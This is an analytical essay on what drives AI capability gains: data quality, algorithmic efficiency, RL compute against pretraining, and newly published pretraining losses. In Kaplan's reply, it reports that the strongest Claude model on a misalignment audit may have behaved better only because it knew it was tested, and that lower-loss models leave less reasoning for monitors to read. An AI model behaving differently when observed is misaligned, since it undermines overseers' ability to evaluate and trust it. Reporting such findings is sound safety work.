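Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to train smaller models for longer, because most of its compute goes into generating rollouts. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, which would be about 2,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens. There is much less good text than that, so a developer who wants a model that is cheap to run also has to decide how much mediocre text to train it on.

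### What better data means

Most pretraining text comes from copies of the public web, and developers improve it in several ways. *Extraction* separates the text of a page from its menus, advertisements and code. Careless extraction can scramble a table or lose the equations in a mathematics lesson. *Deduplication* removes copies and near-copies, such as the same press release on fifty sites, so training doesn't waste compute on memorising them. Developers then filter out poor pages, first with simple rules (too few full sentences, too much repetition) and increasingly with a classifier, a small model that scores every page. They also choose the *mixture*, the shares of code, mathematics, books and ordinary web pages.

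Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face tested classifier filtering in 2024. They had a large Llama model rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more reduced a collection of 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. They then trained small models of the same size on the same number of tokens from each collection. The filtered text raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A stricter filter raised scores further on knowledge tests but lowered them on tests of everyday common sense, so "quality" here evidently means suitability for a purpose.

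Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes the obvious danger that these texts will be too alike. When Claude wrote four stories about a historic event, three were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Giving the model a source, such as a Wikipedia article, makes its output more varied and more accurate. If a program can check the output, as with a software fix, the developer can also discard the failures. However, synthetic data helps only with gaps that people have noticed, and if they notice them through benchmarks, the new data will tend to copy the benchmarks' format.

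### Crossing old recipes with new data

Forecasters often split AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning everything that compute doesn't explain. That second category includes better data, and there is a good case that better data makes up most of it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have nearly the same architecture as Llama 2, which came out almost two years earlier, but are far better at mathematics and code. They were trained on more text, including much more mathematics and code. This suggests that data drove much of the improvement, but Qwen3 also used more compute. A controlled comparison would train old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

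Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, and Han did this on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public text collection and an open model recipe that included the publicly known improvements in architecture, optimiser and settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, has about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole web and selected pages using a classifier trained to predict which ones would improve a model. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and collections, with compute budgets of up to $10^{19}$ operations.

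The models couldn't be ranked by loss, because a model predicts best the kind of text it trained on. The comparison instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and repeated runs with different random seeds to reduce noise. At the largest budget, the change from 2019 to 2025 data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, meaning models trained on the newer data reached the same score with a twelfth of the compute. The change in model recipes gave a multiplier of 3.7.

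The two kinds of improvement were also mostly independent, so new data helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one. Adding a fixed number of points for each recipe to a fixed number for each collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. The savings in compute did not multiply, though. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years.

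The study is the most direct evidence on this question, but its compute budgets are tiny. At 20 tokens per parameter, $10^{19}$ operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters, and a run of $10^{26}$ operations is ten million times larger. Patel and Han think that data quality may matter less at that size. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of it and still learn from the good parts. A strict filter also leaves less text, which the developer then has to repeat many times, and heavy repetition gives worse results than a larger collection of lower average quality. Training far past the Chinchilla ratio requires even more repetition.

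Larger training runs also favour the newer datasets because they need more data. The 290-million-parameter model would need only about six billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could supply without repeating any text, so the experiment mainly measures data quality. A frontier run would use up OpenWebText almost immediately, and the size of later collections would matter far more.

Experiments with small budgets also fail to show much of the value of better model designs. Patel and Han argue that model research contributed mainly by making very large runs possible at all. As models grow, gradients can explode, memory can run out and training can become impossibly slow. Much architecture and systems work removed such obstacles, which never arise in experiments that fit on a few chips.

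The choice of test probably favours data as well, since a classifier that selects pages for their effect on model performance is likely to pick ones that help with the kind of question-answering OLMES measures. The experiment showed that data outweighed model design in pretraining, for small models and easy questions. It left out synthetic data and everything after pretraining, so it doesn't show whether preference data or reinforcement learning environments have had a comparable effect.

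### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates that use real frontier models avoid the problem of scale but give up the controlled comparison. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ like this:

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

The slope $k$ is how much capability extra compute buys, and $b$ stands for the efficiency of the training recipe. To estimate $k$, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since these share a recipe. Three generations of Llama gave an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability each year with less compute by a factor of

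$$e^{0.297/0.168}\approx 6$$

Overall frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, so by this estimate slightly more than half of the progress came from better recipes and the rest from larger training runs.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on $k$. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. If extra compute helps little, as it seemed to with Llama 3.1, the method attributes nearly all of the gain to the recipe. Ho and colleagues define a recipe as algorithms and data together, so their estimate is not evidence that algorithms matter more than data.

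*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. This estimate is sensitive to the starting point. If the first model to reach a given score used compute inefficiently, even an ordinary successor will appear to show a large improvement.

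Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace gains in pretraining efficiency to particular inventions. An earlier estimate had put those gains at a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small model and found that most were worth less than a factor of two. Together the improvements gave a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

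The large gains came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, which current language models use. The other was the switch to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and training tokens. Together they made up nearly nine tenths, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Based on the literature, they estimated that better data selection contributed at most a factor of 3, but they considered that figure too uncertain to include.

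This result covers a different period from Patel and Han's, which it appears to contradict. Their study starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the biggest algorithmic gain. Gundlach and colleagues also ran their experiments on models with under 30 million parameters and extrapolated far beyond that size. Nobody has run either kind of experiment at the size of a frontier model.

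Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. According to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. The largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only most of the releases. Still, Anthropic knows its own training budgets, so it is in a much better position to judge than outsiders, whose estimates of those budgets had typically been too high.

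### Why the categories overlap

Kaplan's statement and the title of Patel and Han's article can both be true, though they sound like opposite answers. The usual measurements define "algorithmic" progress as anything that reduces the compute needed for a given result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used this definition to show that training an image classifier to a 2012 standard took 44 times less compute by 2019. Every model in that comparison was trained on the same images, so the saving came from methods. Language models have no fixed training set, and when a developer doubles a model's efficiency by choosing better text, the usual calculation counts the improvement as an algorithmic gain.

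Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher is hard to classify. Its developers used a familiar design and about the same compute, but trained the model on more than four times as much text. One could attribute the improvement to the extra text or, as Gundlach and colleagues do, to an algorithmic advance, because the developers found a better way to divide a compute budget between model size and training text.

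Some methods also produce large gains only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% in a run of $10^{20}$ operations but improves efficiency by a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. If a developer adopts the design and the larger compute budget together, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI, acknowledges this limitation of "effective compute", the common practice of multiplying real compute by an efficiency factor. It adds that new methods may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they make new abilities possible, and a single factor can't separate the two effects.

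Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers test a filter or an optimiser by training models with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With the same labour, ten times the research compute would make progress 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that more research compute speeds up progress, and Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that compute serves customers, but a company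 whose total compute grows this fast has not shown that it could have made the same progress without scale, even if its individual training runs stay modest.

Synthetic data makes it harder to separate the effects of data quality and scale. A large model uses compute to generate text, a program or another model selects the best of it, and a smaller model trains on the result. The smaller model's developer may credit the improvement only to better data, even though it began with the large model's scale.

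### Whether ability follows data

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* takes the case for data furthest, arguing that models are oddly weak in some areas because those areas have little good training data. Early models wrote recipes and advertisements well because the web is full of them, but were bad at programming and mathematics. Models then improved quickly at programming as developers drew on public repositories, which record finished programs along with every correction and the discussion around it. There are 28 million such repositories, and they gain 500 million accepted changes a year. Models improved at mathematics next, when developers searched the web for exercises and added synthetic problems, using up to a trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-Math. On this account, science remains difficult because published papers leave out most of the failed experiments and arguments that led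 to the results.

The pattern is real, but it has another explanation. Code and mathematics also suit reinforcement learning, because a program can check the answers, and developers have put the most effort into them. Both subjects combine plentiful data, automatic checking and commercial interest, so we can't tell from progress in them which of the three was responsible. A better test would be a subject with a great deal of text but no way of checking answers, or the reverse.

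Games are nearly the opposite case. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess in 2017 without any human games, by playing against itself under the rules. *The Jagged AI Frontier* argues that with superhuman data we would already have superhuman models, and a defender could reply that AlphaZero's own games were superhuman data. But then every rollout in reinforcement learning also counts as data, which makes the claim nearly empty. The more useful question is whether developers have to collect examples of an ability before a model can acquire it, and they don't always have to when there is a reliable way to check the model's results.

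The essay's claim that there are "no notable signs of generalization" is also too strong. In the OpenAI experiments on beneficial traits, training on health conversations alone improved behaviour in other subjects too. It is fairer to say that models generalise unevenly and that developers can't rely on generalisation, as the work on alignment training also found. Size matters too, because larger models learn more from the same data, as the essay acknowledges.

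It makes an exception for feedback, which can show a model what to avoid as well as what to copy. Imitation also can't teach a model to admit ignorance reliably, because the person who wrote the example doesn't know what the model knows. If the examples contain refusals, the model learns to refuse at about the same rate, whether or not it has the answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, so in principle it can reward hedging on the questions that the model gets wrong.

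Once one model has learned such behaviour, other models can learn much of it from text the first one generated. After OpenAI had paid annotators and trained ChatGPT, other developers collected its conversations and fine-tuned their own models on them. Small models learned R1's reasoning in the same way. The developers who copied ChatGPT's style ran no preference training of their own to get it, because the conversations already reflected the work of OpenAI's annotators.

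## Weighing reinforcement learning against pretraining at the frontier

Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about 2% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3 had. For some models released in 2026, reinforcement learning took more compute than pretraining. Outsiders long had little idea what the extra compute achieved, partly because the leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published losses going back several years, so outsiders can now compare models with nearly the same loss but very different later training.

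### What each stage costs

| Model | RL or post-training compute, relative to pretraining | What the ratio counts |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 2% | Arithmetic operations |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 5% | Chip-hours |
| Beam (2026) | over 170% | A minimum |
| Inkling-2-Small (2026) | about 400% | An estimate |

These ratios use different units. DeepSeek's compares about 147,000 chip-hours for R1 and its preliminary model with about 2.8 million for the base model. Chips spend much of reinforcement learning waiting for memory while they generate text, so the ratio is higher when measured in chip-hours than in operations. For example, if a chip ran at 40% of its top speed in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning (invented figures), equal chip-hours would mean four times as many operations in pretraining. A high ratio can also reflect a small amount of pretraining compute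 rather than a large amount of reinforcement learning. Still, these differences can hardly explain a rise from 2% to 170%.

The SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training takes more than half of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic supports the same conclusion, but it comes from outside both companies. Anthropic has begun to publish some of its own figures, including its compute allocation, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of July 13–20, 2026, safety work took about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither category corresponds to a training stage, so these figures can't confirm or correct the SemiAnalysis estimate.

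Developers could increase reinforcement learning so quickly because they started from almost nothing. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute, an 85-fold increase in reinforcement learning, from 0.02 to 1.7 units, raises the total only from 1.02 to 2.7. Another 85-fold increase would raise the total to about 145, or 54 times as much. Total compute may even have fallen for a while. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concludes that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI did not expect the same of GPT-6.

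### Models with the same loss

The new data come from a debate about safety limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses as a start, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. Kaplan's article also compares models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

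| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

The losses and AECI scores are from the two companies' charts, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The last column comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and its scores are within about two points of Anthropic's. Each company measures loss on its own code, so losses can be meaningfully compared only within one company, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) points out. "Claude 3.6" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

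GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, and so do the three Claude models. Most likely, each company kept one base model and changed only the later training. Yet o1 scores 15.5 AECI points above GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 scores 10.5 points above Claude 3.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it.

The table also allows a rough comparison of pretraining and later training as ways to improve a model. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. Between GPT-4o and o1, the score rose by 15.5 points with no change in loss. By this measure, the change in later training produced about one and a half times the gain from GPT-4.5's improved pretraining. If o1's training costs resembled R1's, the change in later training was also far cheaper.

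This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because models with equal loss can still differ in other ways, including better SFT examples and the use of tools. The reasoning models also write much more before they answer. Epoch AI's scores for o1 and o3 come from their "high" reasoning setting, and its score for Claude 3.7 comes from a run that allowed 64,000 tokens of thinking. Claude 3.6 had no such reasoning mode and still scored three or four points higher than Claude 3.5, but Epoch AI's margin of error for Claude 3.6 runs from 129 to 139, so the true gain could be close to zero.

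### When progress on the index sped up

If reinforcement learning gives such large gains, progress on the index should have accelerated when developers adopted it. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Progress in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures, sped up by 40% that October. Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models, though April is five months before OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, in September. The turning point of a fitted line depends on all the scores around it, so this gap isn't strong evidence against a connection.

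In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration that year occurred at OpenAI and that Anthropic's models showed none. Epoch AI's scores support this. OpenAI's models gained about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and about 15 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's gained about 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 14 a year from there to Claude Opus 4.5. The scores of the oldest models are very uncertain (GPT-3.5 could be anywhere from 104 to 122), so OpenAI's early rate is approximate.

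Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025, and nostalgebraist estimates that it was also about a doubling. Many people attribute it to coding agents that help Anthropic's researchers, but nobody explained OpenAI's earlier doubling that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So nostalgebraist suggests that both companies went through the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at different times.

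The explanation is simple and covers both cases, but the evidence for Anthropic is thinner. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, while Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the company's growing research compute. Either AI or more compute would speed up work on every training stage. Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell over the period, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Reinforcement learning can't have caused that drop, because Anthropic measures the loss on the base model.

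### OpenAI's loss curve

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models stayed almost level for a long time and then fell steeply. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but had a similar loss. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3 and reached 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give factors of about four to ten.

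Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's public ECI score rose from 125.8 to 152.0. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. That is a fair reading of the scores, but OpenAI may also have improved its pretraining methods and used them to reach the same loss with a smaller model. Rollouts take less compute on a smaller model, so some of the gains from reinforcement learning may have depended on pretraining progress that didn't lower the loss.

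Pachocki gives pretraining a much larger role. On this view, most other methods are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Pachocki calls the predictor a compressor, because good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent. A token to which a model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a log-perplexity $L$ means an average of

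$$\frac{L}{\ln 2}\ \text{bits per token}$$

GPT-4's 0.91 is 1.31 bits per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is 1.10. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would therefore compress to about 164 kilobytes with GPT-4 and 137 with GPT-6.2 Astra. To save those 27 kilobytes, the newer model has to predict details of the code that GPT-4 could not, and some of them depend on what the program is meant to do.

Pachocki also points to results in mathematics. A model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The timing is suggestive, but models at that level had also undergone a great deal of reinforcement learning. Loss is also of little use for forecasting abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer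 Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Raschka takes a similar position to Pachocki's but divides the roles more clearly, with pretraining supplying knowledge, post-training giving the model access to it, and the software around the model letting the model apply it. If this is right, the equal-loss comparisons show how much of GPT-4o's knowledge OpenAI had left unused, and reinforcement learning should eventually have little unused knowledge left to bring out. On a smaller scale, the dispute over pass@k is also about whether reinforcement learning helps a model use old knowledge better or teaches it new ways to reason. The index scores can't settle this, since either could produce a 15-point gain.

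### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it alone as a limit. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Developers could also make the loss look worse with almost no downside. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or adding a second training objective. Neither need weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. Two base models with different losses may therefore be equally useful starting points. Of the comparisons above, this is more likely to affect the one between GPT-4.5 and o3 than the one between GPT-4o and o1, whose losses match.

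Kaplan's remaining objection is that the two stages can partly replace each other. If developers agreed to stop improving pretraining, they could apply more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. Kaplan thinks this might be more dangerous, because Anthropic runs thousands of training environments and heavy optimisation amplifies any flaw in their rewards. Results from four recent Claude models that went through post-training at the same time offer some support. On an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being observed.

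Pretraining carries a risk too. OpenAI has found that models with lower losses can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan responds that stronger pretraining can also improve the monitors.

### Measurement artefacts and delayed gains

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that some of the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI says the test set is small. A small test set makes small differences unreliable, such as the one between o1 and o3, but a fall from about 0.9 to 0.76 is harder to explain this way.

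OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. This could distort the early part of the curve, since the losses may not be corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more of the text, and an equally good predictor's log-perplexity rises from 0.910 to 0.958. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a sizeable improvement on GPT-4, even though it looks like almost none. The flat stretch would begin later, but the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 would not change as long as all three use the same tokenizer.

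The loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI tests on code, and Raschka gives the share of code in the training mixture as an example of the unglamorous decisions that may still improve pretraining. Adding more code would lower this loss without necessarily improving the model's knowledge of history or medicine. OpenAI hasn't published losses on other kinds of text alongside these, so we can't tell how much of the 2026 fall is specific to code.

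gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the measurements but not the idea that pretraining research suddenly sped up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It was also widely known that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining in those two years. On gw's account, the company solved those problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then used computing capacity that had been waiting for a larger run. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put a very large training run at three or four.

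The published values fit this account well. OpenAI's loss had already dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the flat years after GPT-4 may be the exception. The average fall from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026 is about 0.04 a year, only twice Cotra and Denain's rate for the earlier period. If gw is right, most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came from post-training partly because pretraining was going badly, and the company's record from those years exaggerates the advantage of reinforcement learning.

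Anthropic's curve bends less sharply. Its loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250), then at a rate of about 0.04 a year to an unreleased internal model by November (0.225). In the thread started by backslashN, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov infers from the two curves that both companies now continue pretraining existing base models. If so, some of the points reflect extra training on an old base rather than a new design.

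### Why the index did not jump in 2026

From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.141, about five times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. At the earlier rate of 10 AECI points for every 0.028, that fall would have produced a gain of about 50 points, before counting any further reinforcement learning. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on AECI, 27 points above o3. OpenAI's models gained about 17 points a year over this period, less than the 24 a year between GPT-4o and o3.

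On December 5, METR offered a possible explanation in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR proposes that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use additional output tokens. Improving either can raise benchmark scores. On this account, OpenAI's models advanced mainly by making better use of long answers before 2026, and mainly by predicting better in 2026. To use invented numbers, if token use adds 14 points and prediction adds 3 in one year, and the reverse happens the next, the index rises 17 points in both years. METR's own capability index, like the ECI, shows no break in 2026.

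This would reconcile the loss curve with the index, and it agrees with the equal-loss comparisons, but it is a hypothesis fitted to a handful of models from one company. An index can also understate progress at the top of its scale, where few benchmarks are still hard enough to separate the best models. The two versions of the index give different results there. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on AECI but only 164 on the public ECI. Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration, which may explain some of the difference. A single score also hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and scores 170 in mathematics, but it trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

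### Ord's arguments about efficiency

In essays from 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to put information into a model. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether one attempt succeeded provides an average of

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when $p$ is one half, and only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%. Pretraining on text with a loss of 0.9 supplies about 1.3 bits with every token. If a rollout is 10,000 tokens long, pretraining therefore offers at least 13,000 times as much information per token, and with a million tokens per rollout, at least 1.3 million times as much. The problem gets worse as developers move to longer tasks.

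The calculation is sound as an upper limit on what a pass-or-fail reward can teach, but it treats all bits as equally valuable. Most of the information in a web page concerns details such as which of two synonyms the writer chose, while the one bit from a software task indicates whether the program works. A few bits can also have a large effect when the model already has most of what it needs, as LIMA's small training set showed. R1's training used about a twentieth of the compute of pretraining and greatly improved reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inefficiency makes the stage a poor use of compute.

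Developers have also found ways to get more than one bit of information from an attempt. A rubric scores several points separately. In multi-teacher distillation, a specialist model gives the student a signal on every token, though developers must first train the specialist with ordinary rewards. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for long tasks that are scored only once, at the end, which make up a growing share of reinforcement learning.

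Ord also argues that much of the gain comes from longer answers rather than better ones. He compared models with and without reasoning on three benchmarks and attributed roughly 60% to 90% of the improvement to the additional text the reasoning models wrote. Longer answers add to the cost of every query, whereas a developer pays for better pretraining once. Using OpenAI's charts for o1, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow about 10,000-fold to match the improvement from 100 times as much reasoning.

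One reply is that the training makes the extra text useful. Given ten times as many tokens, a model without reasoning training may repeat itself or stop early, whereas o1 can notice an error and try another method. In its note, METR treats this ability as a kind of progress in its own right. The effects of training and longer answers are therefore hard to separate, as are those of algorithms and scale, because in both pairs each makes the other more valuable. The reply doesn't answer Ord's point about cost, though, and an index that sets no limit on tokens doesn't measure that cost.

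### How much of this is human feedback

Very little of the gain in the equal-loss comparisons can come from human preferences, because GPT-4o, o1 and the Claude models are all finished assistants that went through some kind of preference training. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI mainly added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (RLVR), so the 15.5 points are evidence about RLVR and longer reasoning. The closest thing to a direct test of human feedback on such measures is the old comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF, where the average exam score hardly changed. Like those exams, the benchmarks that make up the ECI don't measure most of what preference training is for, so it could have almost no effect on the ECI and still have a large effect on whether people want to use the model.

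Human feedback probably also accounts for only a small part of the compute. In Microsoft AI's production run, a typical instruction-following rollout took 2 minutes and a typical software task took 93. If a run had nine instruction-following rollouts for every software task, the instruction-following ones would make up 90% of the rollouts but only 16% of the total time (18 of every 111 minutes). This is a rough guide, since duration isn't the same as compute and programs check many instruction-following tasks too. But it shows how a developer can run many chat rollouts and still use most of its reinforcement learning compute on other tasks.

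Compute is a poor measure of what human feedback costs, however, because the main expense is people's time. Lambert estimated that Meta spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million chip-hours, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. On these figures, the preference data cost at least about a sixth as much as the training compute, and perhaps a third.

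Human feedback has become hard to distinguish from other feedback. Reflection AI collected at most 1,500 human judgements for Beam each fortnight, but used them to calibrate the judge model that scored the rollouts. The human share is tiny if we count only those labels, but much larger if we count every rollout whose reward depends indirectly on them. Neither count includes model judges that follow a written rubric if nobody has checked them against people's choices, even though people wrote the rubric.

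OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the figures that would distinguish these cases. The losses were measured before any human feedback, and the index scores after all stages of training. To estimate the contribution of human feedback, outsiders would need to know how much reinforcement learning compute goes to rewards from programs, from rubric-based judges and from models trained on human choices, and how recent the human choices behind each judge are. They would also need index scores and blind preference results for the same model with and without its preference stage.
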